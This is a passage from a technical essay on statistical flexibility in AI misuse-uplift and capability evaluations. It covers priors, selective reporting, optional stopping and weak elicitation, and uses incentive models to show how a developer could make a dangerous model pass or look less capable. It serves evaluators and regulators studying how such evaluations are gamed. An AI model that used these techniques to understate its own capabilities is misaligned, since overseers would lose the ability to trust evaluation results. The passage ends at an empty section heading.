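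For the posterior probability of doubling to be 5% in the uplift example, a normal prior centred on no uplift must have a standard deviation of about 0.82. The AI model also passes under any narrower normal prior with the same centre.

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.82 has a 95% range from about one fifth to fivefold. Under this prior, the probability of at least a doubling is 20% before the trial. The prior supplies 39% of the posterior precision and changes the verdict from fail to pass, yet few readers would object to it, and an analyst could plausibly call it weakly informative.

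A prior this mild is enough because the flat-prior result, 7.7%, was already close to the cut-off. *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018) makes a corresponding point about significance tests, where a relatively vague sceptical prior can overturn a borderline result but overturning a clear result takes a tighter prior. The change in outcome is therefore partly due to the cut-off. A decision-maker would have little reason to treat 7.7% from one analysis differently from 5.0% from another, but a pass-or-fail rule separates them.

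Moving the prior's centre could also clear the AI model. With the forecast-based prior's standard deviation kept at 0.5, the centre would have to drop from a ratio of 2.25 to 1.23 or lower. That would replace the forecasters' prediction with one of almost no effect, which is much harder to present as a technical choice.

Statisticians mostly use the backwards calculation to challenge claims that a treatment works. *p-Values for Credibility* (2017) applies it to a treatment's effect on complete pain relief after 48 hours. A sceptical prior with a 95% range from 0.55 to 1.83 is just enough to make the published benefit non-significant. Readers can compare that range with earlier trials to judge whether that much scepticism is reasonable. In a misuse study, the same prior would help the sponsor by weakening the evidence of harm.

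According to Held and colleagues, some statisticians reject the method because it allows "cheating", meaning that someone can choose a prior to get the posterior they want. Others reply that the method doesn't have to lead to cheating. Both positions seem right, because the outcome depends on who does the calculation and whether they publish it. A developer could privately find the widest prior that clears its AI model, then present that prior as if it had started there. A reviewer could use the same arithmetic to show that the verdict holds only for someone whose prior is centred on no effect and gives a 95% probability that uplift is below fivefold.

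### The classical counterpart

The reversed classical test takes "AI access at least doubles success" as its null hypothesis. The p-value is 0.077, so the analyst can't rule out at least a doubling at the 5% level. The p-value for "at least triples" is 0.020, which is low enough to rule it out. Both p-values match the flat-prior probabilities because the arithmetic is identical when the likelihood is a bell curve. The score test, the kind of method used for the published confidence interval, gives p-values of 0.069 and 0.014, which lead to the same conclusions.

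The classical analyst is therefore just as free to choose the threshold and the cut-off. But once the test and threshold are set, the classical analysis has no quantity like the prior that can outweigh the data.

Suppose AI access doubled the success rate from the control group's 6.6%. If researchers ran many trials of this size, the classical test would wrongly clear the AI model about 5% of the time, as intended. The sceptical prior with its 5% cut-off would clear it about half the time. The 5% in the Bayesian rule is a degree of belief, so it limits how often the rule gives false reassurance only if the prior is right. The forecast-based prior would lead to this error less than 1% of the time, but it would also almost never clear a harmless AI model.

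In practice, however, most analysts test for any difference instead of testing whether they can rule out a doubling. With that test, the Hong trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. A reader who treats "no significant difference" as reassurance would therefore be wrong more often than someone who used the sceptical prior.

How much a prior adds to the risk of false reassurance therefore depends on the test it is compared with. A sceptical prior raises the rate of false reassurance about tenfold compared with a classical test that has to rule out a specific uplift, but doesn't raise it compared with the customary test when that test is read carelessly.

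The stricter classical test would fail to clear most harmless AI models. If AI access made no difference, a trial of this size would rule out a doubling only about 30% of the time. A developer with good independent reasons to expect no uplift couldn't use them in the test. This is the best argument for an informative prior, and it means outsiders can't assume that a developer who proposes one is acting in bad faith.

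### A different statistical model

Changing the statistical model in Hong and colleagues' later Bayesian analysis, which pooled all five tasks, barely moves the probability of a doubling for the core sequence, from 7.7% with the flat prior to about 7%. The researchers do not report the second figure. It is an approximation that assumes the log ratio follows a bell curve over their credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The same assumption reproduces their 78% probability of any uplift.

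The probability barely changes at this threshold because pooling raised the central estimate from 0.79 to 1.32 but also narrowed the interval, and the two effects nearly cancel. For a tripling, the narrower interval has the larger effect, and the probability falls from 2.0% to about 0.3%. Pooling raises the probability of any uplift, a threshold of 1, from about 36% to 78%. The same modelling decision can therefore favour the developer, harm it or make little difference, depending on the threshold.

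The choice of which quantity to report matters more here. For the "typical" laboratory task, the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 implies about a 13% probability of a doubling, nearly twice the figure for the core sequence. Both probabilities come from the same fitted model and priors.

A classical analyst could also pool the tasks, using a regression with similar terms for tasks and people. Classical and Bayesian analysts therefore have mostly the same freedom in choosing a statistical model. Only the Bayesian analyst also chooses priors within the model, such as the one for variation between tasks.

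### What a larger trial would change

If the trial had ten times as many people and the same success rates, 40 of 770 with AI and 50 of 760 without, the standard error would fall to 0.206. The posterior medians would be close together, at 0.79 with the flat prior, 0.84 with the sceptical one and 0.92 with the forecast-based one. The probability of a doubling would drop below 0.003% under all three priors, so the choice of prior would no longer affect the decision.

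The developer would need far fewer people than that to pass. At the observed success rates, a total of about 200 would be enough with the flat prior and about 400 with the forecast-based one, while the sceptical prior requires none. A developer that falls just short could therefore recruit about 50 more novices, at considerable expense and with the risk that they succeed more often, or argue for a mildly sceptical prior at no cost.

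More participants also don't guarantee that the priors will agree. They agree in the ten-times-larger trial partly because its result is far from the threshold. If 75 of the 770 people in the AI group had succeeded, the observed ratio would be 1.48. The probability of a doubling would be 4.3% with the flat prior, 0.8% with the sceptical one and 6.2% with the forecast-based one. Even with 1,530 participants, the AI model would pass under the first two priors and fail under the third.

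### Reporting the whole range

A table of results under several priors, like the one for the Hong trial, is the simplest way to show how much the prior matters. Readers can see at once whether the conclusion holds under each prior. But the analyst chooses which priors to include, and a developer could list three versions of a sceptical prior and report that the finding is robust. Publishing the backwards calculation avoids this problem because it shows the boundary between priors that lead to a pass and those that lead to a fail, so readers can check which side their own beliefs fall on.

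Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, propose a more general tool, the hacking interval. It runs from the smallest to the largest value of a result that an analyst could get from the same data while making only reasonable choices. They use "hacking" to mean honest researchers' choices among defensible options, including priors as well as variables, outliers and estimators. They worry that researchers who can see the result of each choice tend to drift towards the result they hoped for, even unintentionally.

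One version of the hacking interval requires an explicit list of permitted choices. If the permitted choices in the Hong example are the three priors, the interval for the probability of a doubling runs from 0.8% to 25%, which includes the 5% cut-off, so the verdict is not robust. For a tripling, the interval runs from 0.01% to 4.4%, which is below the cut-off, so all three priors give the same verdict.

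The other version, called a tethered hacking interval, needs no list. It allows any model that fits the observed data nearly as well as the best one. Coker and colleagues prove that in standard cases it equals an ordinary likelihood-based confidence interval. That makes it less useful against a convenient prior, because the data from a small trial are compatible with priors that have very different implications.

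The list is also the weak point of the first version, because a developer that writes its own list can make the interval as narrow as it likes. Coker and colleagues want the list to reflect what reasonable researchers across the scientific community might choose, but uplift research is too new to have norms about which choices are reasonable. They decided against building every possible choice into one large Bayesian model because that model would need many more priors, usually with no evidence to support them, and could make the original problem worse.

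Hacking intervals have an advantage over most safeguards because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Coker and colleagues point out that even unbiased researchers would reach different conclusions from the same data. They also suggest that if a field's hacking intervals are wide but its published results fall close together, its researchers may share a bias. Outsiders could test developers' uplift studies this way if enough developers published their data.

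Bayes factor functions show how a result changes across a range of priors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, and *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* describes it as the degree to which the data should change their relative plausibility. If the data are four times as probable under "no uplift" as under "some uplift", the odds in favour of no uplift should rise fourfold, whatever they were before. But to calculate how probable the data are under "some uplift", the analyst still needs a prior for how large the uplift would be. Johnson, Pramanik and Shudde (2023), in *Bayes factor functions for reporting outcomes of hypothesis tests*, suggest plotting the Bayes factor against the size of the hypothesised effect instead of picking one size.

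A simplified version for the Hong trial compares no uplift with one exact risk ratio at a time:

| Hypothesised risk ratio | How many times better "no uplift" predicts the data |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 7.7 |
| 5 | about 50 |

The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold increase, moderate evidence against a threefold increase and almost no evidence against a 50% increase. Readers can look up the strength of evidence against the increase that worries them, so the developer can no longer control the answer by choosing a single alternative hypothesis.

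The shape of the prior is still a choice, however, and it can matter a great deal. In *On Bayes factor functions*, Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025) analyse a study of 100 observations whose result is one standard error from zero. They first use an "inverse-moment" prior, which assumes that any real effect is unlikely to be close to zero. With the prior's peaks at half a standard deviation, the evidence for no effect reaches about 150 to 1. They then use a Cauchy prior, a bell-like curve with heavy tails that is highest at zero, and match its spread to the distance between those peaks. The evidence for no effect is then between 3 to 1 and 20 to 1. A developer that wanted to emphasise a lack of uplift would prefer the inverse-moment prior.

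Datta and colleagues recommend that shape because, on average, it gives more support to whichever hypothesis is true than common alternatives do, provided the prior is reasonably wide. For misuse risk, though, the assumption behind it needs defending, because a small uplift spread over many users could still matter. These functions also compare an effect with exactly zero, while a safety decision usually depends on whether uplift exceeds a threshold.

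### An evaluator that published its alternatives

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides a real example of this kind of disclosure. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Unlike an uplift study, this measures what AI models can do on their own, but the statistical problem is similar because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models.

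METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) first describes a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that pulled the slope of each curve towards zero. Such a penalty acts like a normal prior centred on zero, although nobody had intended it as a belief about AI models. Removing it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

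METR then tried other reasonable analyses on Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at that point, which had a standard estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the estimate fell because the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks involve. Training on those tasks could also have explained the drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes. Combining both changes with a curve that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks gave 5 hours 9 minutes, less than half the original figure.

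The standard curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its performance improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and extended it towards longer tasks. Of the curves tested, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks used the same slope for every AI model. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours.

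Most of the alternatives lowered the estimate. A developer that wanted its AI model to look less capable could therefore have picked one of those, justified the choice on sound technical grounds and reported an estimate of about five hours without inventing anything. Because METR published the alternatives side by side, a reader can recognise such a choice.

METR says that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within its confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. It has not yet worked through a fully Bayesian version. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an article on the same measurements, one contributor warned that such an analysis would be "very prior-driven" with a single public data point per task. METR's *Time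 Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that increasing the number of tasks by a third and doubling the number of long ones reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

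## Simulations of selective reporting in Bayesian and classical analysis

The calculations for the Hong trial changed the prior but used the same data. The best-known simulations of selective reporting instead keep the prior fixed and measure how often classical and Bayesian methods produce a false finding when an imaginary analyst adds participants, switches outcomes or drops groups.

### A song that made people younger

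This work began with a deliberately absurd experiment in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011). The paper reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard an instrumental track (P = 0.040). The experiment used real participants and a standard statistical method.

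The researchers then published what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, not 20, and some had listened to a children's song. They had checked the results after about every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked eleven questions besides date of birth and chosen one answer, father's age, to adjust for. Without that adjustment, the difference fell to 0.9 years and was not significant (P = 0.33).

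In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) tested whether a Bayesian analysis of the song result would catch the error. It did not, and the 95% credible interval supported the rejuvenating effect as strongly as the classical interval had.

Simonsohn then simulated many experiments in which nothing had any effect. The Bayesian analyst in these simulations used the Bayes factor, which is higher when the data favour an effect. A value above 3 is conventionally substantial evidence for an effect, and a value below one third is substantial evidence for the null. Dienes (2016) traces this convention to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Values in between are inconclusive. Simonsohn compared a Bayes factor above 3 with a p-value below 0.01 because the two standards are about equally strict in practice.

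In the simplest version, the analyst tested 20 people per group and added 10 more to each if the first result was disappointing. That raised the rate of false findings from 1% to 1.7% with p-values, and with Bayes factors it was 1.8%. An analyst who was also willing to choose among three outcomes, drop a condition and drop outliers got a false finding 20.1% of the time with p-values and 20.8% with Bayes factors.

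An earlier simulation by Simmons and colleagues, with a similar set of four practices, produced false-positive rates of 21.5% at the 0.01 level and 61% at the usual 0.05 level. In both simulations, the main protection was therefore a strict threshold, which either Bayesian or classical analysts could adopt.

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level and reports only the significant results, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that selective reporting does not raise the type I error rate, because the 64% applies to the whole set of 20 hypotheses and the rate for the single hypothesis in the published paper is still 5%. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias the wider conclusions people draw, and a decision about releasing an AI model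 is one of these.

### What the choice of prior adds

Bayesian analysis gave no protection against selective reporting in Simonsohn's simulation, but it didn't make the problem worse. The simulated analyst used one default prior throughout, so the simulation doesn't measure how much more someone could distort the results by also choosing the prior.

Simmons and colleagues had already argued that this freedom would make matters worse. They rejected Bayesian statistics as a remedy because it gives researchers a new set of analyses to try on top of the classical ones, and because it requires extra judgements in each study, such as the prior. Coker and colleagues make the same point about priors. Both groups argued their case without measuring the effect.

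*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) uses a coin-tossing example to show how much the prior can matter. Three priors give Bayes factors of 0.5, 8.78 and 0.66 in favour of the null from the same data. By the usual convention, an analyst using the second prior would report substantial evidence that the coin is fair, while analysts using the other two would report nothing conclusive.

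A brief search found no simulations in which the analyst picks the prior after seeing the data. A simple case with a known formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst tests whether the average of 20 measurements differs from zero, using a normal prior centred on zero with the same standard deviation as the individual measurements. If there is no real effect, the Bayes factor in favour of one exceeds 3 in 1.9% of experiments. This rises to 2.9% if the analyst picks the most favourable prior width after seeing the data, and to 13.8% if the analyst also picks the centre and narrows the prior around the observed result.

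So choosing the prior's width adds little here, while choosing its centre adds a lot. The 13.8% is an upper limit, since a prior centred exactly on the result would look suspicious to anyone who saw both. It is still below the 20% that Simonsohn's analyst reached without changing the prior. These figures are for an analyst who wants to find an effect, though, and the prior's width is much more useful to one who doesn't.

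### Modelling how the data reached the reader

Bayesians have a good reply to Simonsohn, and he quotes part of it. In their textbook, Andrew Gelman and colleagues treat how the values came to be observed as part of the data. An analyst who hides the selection has therefore used the wrong likelihood, and the error is in the analysis, not in Bayes' rule.

Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, works out what the right likelihood would be. Imagine a research assistant who repeats an experiment until the result falls very close to 20, then hands over only that result. A naive analysis concludes that the true value is about 20. Write θ for the true value, x for the reported result, C for the range of results that the assistant would hand over, and x′ for the result of any single run. For a result inside C, the corrected likelihood is:

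$$p(x \mid \theta, \text{selection}) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)}{\Pr(x' \in C \mid \theta)}$$

If the true value is far from 20, a result near 20 is improbable, but any single run is also unlikely to land in C. When C is narrow, the numerator and denominator shrink in proportion and θ cancels out. The reported number then carries no information about θ, so the posterior equals the prior.

Giordano thinks the belief that Bayesians are immune comes from a careless reading of older work. A 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage considered rules for ending data collection that are certain to be met eventually, with all the data kept. Under those conditions the denominator is 1, so nothing needs correcting. They gave the exception of a naturalist who counts no lions drinking at a waterhole because lions chased him away, and apologised for not having a serious example, which selective reporting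 would have given them.

A reader who discards a tainted study is left with only the prior. This is awkward for misuse risk, because the sceptical prior from the Hong calculations clears the AI model without any data.

The correction also requires knowing what the analyst did. Suppose a developer with no registered plan published the Hong trial's counts as its only outcome. With a flat prior, they imply a 7.7% probability of at least a doubling. Now suppose the developer had measured k independent outcomes, all equally precise and with the same true uplift, and had published the lowest. The corrected probability is:

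$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^k$$

That gives 21% for three outcomes and 33% for five. (Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome in advance, so the correction doesn't apply to their trial.)

The published counts don't help the reader work out k. A low ratio could come from low uplift and one honest measurement, or from higher uplift and several attempts, and with a flat prior that ratio is equally probable for every k. The reader can only guess k, and the answer depends on the guess. Coker and colleagues raise this objection to putting a prior on analysts' decisions, since anyone can argue that a given prior is wrong.

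When there are many studies of the same kind, a reader can look for signs of selection across the set. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) presents two statistical models for this. The p-hacking model did well on simulated data, but it assumes that analysts can always reach the result they want, when most give up at some point. There are also few uplift studies, and they measure different things, so there are not yet many that can be compared in this way. So without disclosure, the Bayesian reply is right in principle but of little practical use to an outsider.

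### Stopping when the result looks good

The sharpest disagreement is about optional stopping, which means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. It matters for uplift studies because stopping a study early when its results are clear would save money. The t-test is a standard way to compare averages. In simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues, a Bayesian version that could stop early needed considerably smaller samples on average than the usual test.

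Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect whose size he drew at random from the prior. Each one ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. He then compared the final odds with how many experiments had come from each hypothesis. Among experiments that ended at 3.5 to 1 for the null, for example, about 3.5 times as many came from the null as from the alternative, with or without early stopping.

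The result is correct, and de Heide and Grünwald (2017) agree in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. But they object that it averages over effects drawn from the prior, which is reassuring only if the prior describes the effects one would really meet. When they reran the test with a single plausible effect size, the odds were slightly off with a fixed number of observations and badly off with early stopping. In experiments that stopped early, the odds overstated the evidence.

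They found the same with data like an uplift trial's, which count successes and failures in two groups. In one simulation, each group had 100 people, and the true success rates were either 50% in both groups or 45% in one and 55% in the other. The claimed odds were roughly right when the sample size was fixed, but they no longer had even a rough relationship to the true odds when researchers could stop early.

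Rouder's defence therefore holds for someone who believes the prior enough to bet at its odds. De Heide and Grünwald offered such a bet to several Bayesians who used a popular default prior for a success rate. The prior implies that a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% is about ten times as probable as a rate within one point of 50%. Most of them refused to bet at those odds. Like most analysts, they were using a prior because it is convenient and has good mathematical properties.

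Some default priors, including the usual one for comparing two success rates, depend on the planned sample size or the stopping rule. If researchers stop early, it is unclear which prior they should have used.

One classical guarantee can also hold under optional stopping. If the null hypothesis specifies a single exact value, such as a 50% chance of heads, and the analyst rejects it only when the odds in its favour fall below 1 to 20, the type I error rate stays below 5% however often the analyst looks. But "no difference between the groups" does not specify a single value, because the success rate they would share is unknown. De Heide and Grünwald list this guarantee, too, as failing for the default test of two success rates.

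Rouder's argument, applied to a developer, implies that if the prior is right, no more than 5% of the AI models that pass a 5% cut-off will really double people's success, whatever the stopping rule. A regulator who doesn't share the prior may instead want to know how often a model that does double success would pass. With a flat prior and one look at the data, at the end, such a model would pass about 5% of the time. If the developer looks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the probability of a doubling drops below 5%, such a model would pass about 13% of the time. Rouder suggested that researchers might state such stopping rules before collecting data, which would at least let the regulator calculate the 13% figure.

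### The same practices in reverse

All these simulations of selective reporting assume an analyst who gains from finding an effect, so each of Simonsohn's practices must be reversed to model a developer who gains from finding little or no misuse risk.

| To find an effect | To find no uplift |
|---|---|
| Add participants until the result is significant | Stop while the study is too small to show a difference |
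| Report the outcome with the largest effect | Report an outcome that almost nobody achieves |
| Drop a condition that showed nothing | Drop the condition with the best tools or the fewest refusals |
| Exclude outliers that hide the effect | Exclude unusually successful people in the AI group |

Weak elicitation also belongs on the right-hand side. Elicitation is the effort researchers put into getting the best performance out of an AI model, for instance by training participants to use it. A developer could put little effort into elicitation before the study begins, and no later analysis of the data would reveal how much uplift better-trained participants would have had.

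Suppose an AI model really doubles success, and the developer measures three independent outcomes, each with about the same success rates as the Hong trial's primary outcome. The table uses the single-outcome rates from the Hong calculations to estimate how often the developer would get a reassuring result with one outcome fixed in advance, and with outcome-switching, where the developer picks the most reassuring of the three.

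| Analysis | One fixed outcome | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test, reading "not significant" as safe | 64% | 95% |
| Test that must rule out a doubling, or flat prior | 5% | 14% |
| Sceptical prior | about 50% | about 88% |
| Forecast-based prior | under 1% | under 3% |

Real outcomes overlap, so the true increases would be smaller. Even so, the same selective reporting produces false reassurance 14% of the time with a flat prior and 88% of the time with a sceptical one. Simonsohn's simulation did not combine this selective reporting with a sceptical prior. A developer set on a null result still wouldn't need Bayesian methods, because the rate of false reassurance is 95% with the usual classical test.

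Such a developer could also use a Bayes factor, this time with a wide prior instead of a narrow one. If the prior for "some effect" includes many enormous effects, data from a small real effect fit "no effect" better. Simonsohn (2015) showed this with a default prior in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*. He compared studies that each had a 50% chance of detecting the effect with a classical test. The Bayesian test wrongly supported the null about 5% of the time when the effect was fairly large, and about five times as often when it was small. He also reanalysed a Facebook experiment in which pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.39%. The classical result was significant (P = 0.02), but the Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1.

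In the Hong trial, a normal prior for the log risk ratio with a standard deviation of 1 gives an inconclusive Bayes factor of 1.75 in favour of no uplift. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 raises the Bayes factor to 3.0, enough to report substantial evidence for the null. The wider prior puts 95% of its probability on risk ratios between 1/50 and 50, so a reader might well think it cautious. Used as an ordinary prior, it leaves about a 7% probability that AI access at least doubles success, so the AI model would still fail the 5% rule. An analyst who can widen the prior without limit can make any result favour the null. In the earlier example, by contrast, choosing the width could raise the false-positive rate only from 1.9% to 2.9%.

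Gelman agreed with Simonsohn's criticism but pointed out that people can do Bayesian inference all their lives without computing a Bayes factor. Hong and colleagues estimated the size of the uplift instead, which avoids the problem Simonsohn raised.

A post on Data Colada, the blog where Simonsohn published both simulations, examined ten psychology papers and found that most seemed to report Bayes factors to present non-significant findings as support for the null. Schreiner and Kunde (2024), in *A cautionary note against selective applications of the Bayes factor*, simulated researchers who run a classical test first and compute a Bayes factor only if the result is not significant. When a real effect existed, this greatly overstated the evidence for the null. More informative priors reduced the bias, but Schreiner and Kunde recommend choosing one approach and using it for every result. The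 procedure looks careful, and a developer could follow it without trying to hide anything, by publishing a Bayes factor only after a non-significant uplift trial.

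## Economic models of an analyst who gains from the answer

The simulations fixed the analyst's behaviour in advance and counted the errors, but in economic models the analyst chooses how to act. These models treat a study as a game between a principal and an agent. The principal, such as a regulator, announces the rules first. The agent, such as a drug company or an AI developer, knows more about the product and then does whatever benefits it most. A good rule still works when the agent tries to get around it.

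### When a dangerous product is worth testing

Tetenov modelled a regulator that approves or rejects a product after a trial in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), having described the setting earlier in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information* (2012). The product's proponents gain from approval even if it does harm, know things about its quality that the regulator doesn't, and must pay for the trial before they see the results. A developer that funds an uplift study is in much the same position.

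Suppose a developer knows that its AI model doubles novices' success, which is enough for the regulator to want to stop it. A study costs c, passing is worth R, and the model has a probability q of passing anyway. The developer's expected profit from running the study is qR − c, so the study isn't worth paying for if:

$$q \le \frac{c}{R}$$

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drug trial that costs $10 million and gives a useless drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval brings in $100 million, the maker of a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1 and the trial detects an effective drug 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be useless, even though the trial works as designed.

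If an AI developer's study costs $1 million and the release is worth $1 billion, the bound is 0.1%. The table applies these illustrative figures to the decision rules from the earlier calculations, for a trial the size of Hong and colleagues'.

| Rule for clearing the AI model | Chance that a model that doubles success passes | Developer's expected profit from testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test, reading "not significant" as safe | 64% | $639 million |
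| Sceptical prior, 5% cut-off | about 50% | about $499 million |
| Flat prior, 5% cut-off, five looks at the data | 13% | $129 million |
| Flat prior, or a test that must rule out a doubling | 5% | $49 million |
| Forecast-based prior, 5% cut-off | under 1% | up to $9 million |
| Any rule that meets the bound | 0.1% or less | zero or a loss |

The regulator needs only c and R to use this bound, so it doesn't have to agree with the developer on a prior. It could even accept a Bayesian analysis with the developer's own prior, as long as somebody checks how often a dangerous model would pass. Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator that doesn't know how many bad products exist gets the best worst-case result by making sure that no developer can profit from putting a bad product through a trial. If developers could profit this way, they would enter enough bad products that the harm from those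 that passed by luck would outweigh the benefit of the good ones.

The argument also gives a reason to cap one type of error, which standard decision theory doesn't. Tetenov points out that both Bayesian and frequentist criteria generally balance the two types against each other.

However, the cap makes it harder for harmless AI models to pass. For a harmless model, a trial of 153 people would rule out a doubling at the 0.1% level less than 3% of the time, compared with about 30% at the 5% level. A larger trial is more informative, and its higher cost raises c/R and therefore the cap. If $1 million pays for 153 people and costs rise in proportion, a trial of about 1,250 people would cost $8 million and have a cap of 0.8%, and a harmless model would pass about 80% of the time.

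### Where AI release departs from the model

The result depends heavily on R. Tetenov estimates c/R at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which would justify a looser test than the customary 5%. Bates and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion for cheap trials of very profitable drugs. If the trials cost $50 million and approval brought a profit of $100 billion, a company could expect to gain about $13 million by testing a placebo, even if approval required two successful trials.

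For an AI model, R is the difference in value to the developer between passing and failing, which may be much less than the value of the release. If failing only delays the release, at a cost of $50 million, a $1 million study gives a bound of 2%. The cost of training the model doesn't count towards c because the developer has already paid it.

The formula assumes a risk-neutral developer, one that cares only about average profit. Bates and colleagues show that a risk-averse company with a bad product would also stay out, although some companies with good products might too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) develops this case. A developer that needs a successful release to survive might gamble instead, and then the bound would be too loose.

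The formula also leaves out penalties after release, though Bates and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and a damaged reputation deter companies too. If a developer expects to lose an amount D after releasing a dangerous model, the bound becomes c/(R − D). In the example, an expected loss of $500 million would double the bound to 0.2%. But misuse mostly harms third parties, and it could be hard to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without a particular chatbot, so a developer may expect to pay for only part of the damage.

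A larger difference from AI development is that, in the model, a company can't win approval without a trial. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, but many AI developers write the safety frameworks that govern their own releases. The bound therefore describes a rule that these developers would have to impose on themselves.

The model also does not allow the agent to influence the result once the trial begins. If elicitation is weak enough, a dangerous AI model will pass as often as a harmless one, whatever the protocol's stated error rate. A related model of scientific publishing, by Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), includes manipulation by researchers.

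Extra attempts matter only if they are cheap. A developer that pays for a new study each time loses money on average, provided every study meets the bound, but measuring a second outcome on the same participants costs almost nothing. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) concludes that corrections for multiple tests are appropriate to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses. The researcher should divide a single error allowance among the hypotheses if all costs are fixed, whereas no correction is necessary if costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Uplift studies are close to the fixed-cost case, so a developer that can pass on any of three outcomes should face a stricter test on each.

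The most doubtful assumption is that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know this about their drugs. If passing earns a developer $1 billion, the study costs $1 million, and safe models pass 80% of the time, the test is worth taking for any developer that sees more than a 1 in 800 chance that its model is safe, even if no dangerous model could pass. A strict test would therefore deter very few developers, but it would still limit the share of submitted dangerous models that pass.

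Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider an agent that has only a private prior, and use the agent's behaviour to learn about that prior. A short calculation shows how this can work. A developer that willingly pays for the study must believe that its overall chance of passing is at least c/R. If a dangerous model passes with probability at most q, the developer's own beliefs imply that a model that passes has at most a qR/c chance of being dangerous. To cap that chance at 5% in the example, the regulator would have to set q to 0.005%, twenty times stricter than the basic bound. The regulator doesn't need to ask for the prior, but the result depends on how accurate the developer's beliefs are, and an overconfident developer would still pay.

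### Why a filed plan helps when interests differ

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, study selective reporting directly. In their model, the analyst knows more than the decision-maker about which results are available and what the truth is likely to be. The analyst can leave results out but can't falsify them. Because experiments sometimes fail, the decision-maker can't tell whether a missing result ever existed.

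In one example, the analyst may have up to ten results, each available with a probability between 50% and 90%. A naive decision-maker treats whatever the analyst reports as the full set and applies a 5% test. The analyst reports the most favourable subset, and the test rejects a true null nearly 50% of the time. A decision-maker who insists on seeing all ten results avoids this manipulation but almost never detects a real effect, because at least one result is nearly always unavailable.

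Kasy and Spiess work out which decision rules can be enforced against such an analyst. The rule must never leave the analyst worse off for reporting an additional result, or the analyst would hide it. It must also give the analyst reason to reveal its private knowledge truthfully before seeing the data. For a hypothesis test, the best rule that meets both conditions lets the analyst register any valid test of the full data. The decision-maker then applies that test and assumes the worst about any missing data. If a developer registered five laboratory tasks and reported four, the regulator would treat the fifth as if it had shown the greatest possible uplift.

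A Bayesian who analyzes data only for her own use doesn't need a preregistered analysis plan, because the only person she could hide results from is herself. Kasy and Spiess show that an analyst and a decision-maker with the same goals don't need one either, even if the analyst knows more. A plan becomes useful when the analyst knows more than the decision-maker and also has different goals. Readers can therefore be right to ask a statistician for a plan even if she correctly sees no need for one herself.

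The decision-maker also needs the plan to make use of the analyst's expertise, because an analyst who has already seen the results will claim whatever knowledge suits them. In a numerical example with expert forecasts, the best possible plan gives an average 52% chance of detecting an effect, and a simple standard test gives 50%. When the analyst isn't sure which results will be available, the figures drop to 32% and 26%. A regulator could therefore require simple plans with little loss in the chance of detecting an effect, as long as the developer can be fairly sure of collecting its data.

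The model assumes that the analyst and the decision-maker start from a common prior and differ only because the analyst has extra information. In a misuse study, the prior may be in dispute. The registered test would still protect against false reassurance, because it must be valid whatever the prior, but the dispute makes it harder to say which test is best. Andrews and Shapiro (2020) model an analyst who reports to an audience with differing beliefs or aims, and find that the best report can be very different from the one classical theory recommends.

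### A prior filed in advance can still be slanted

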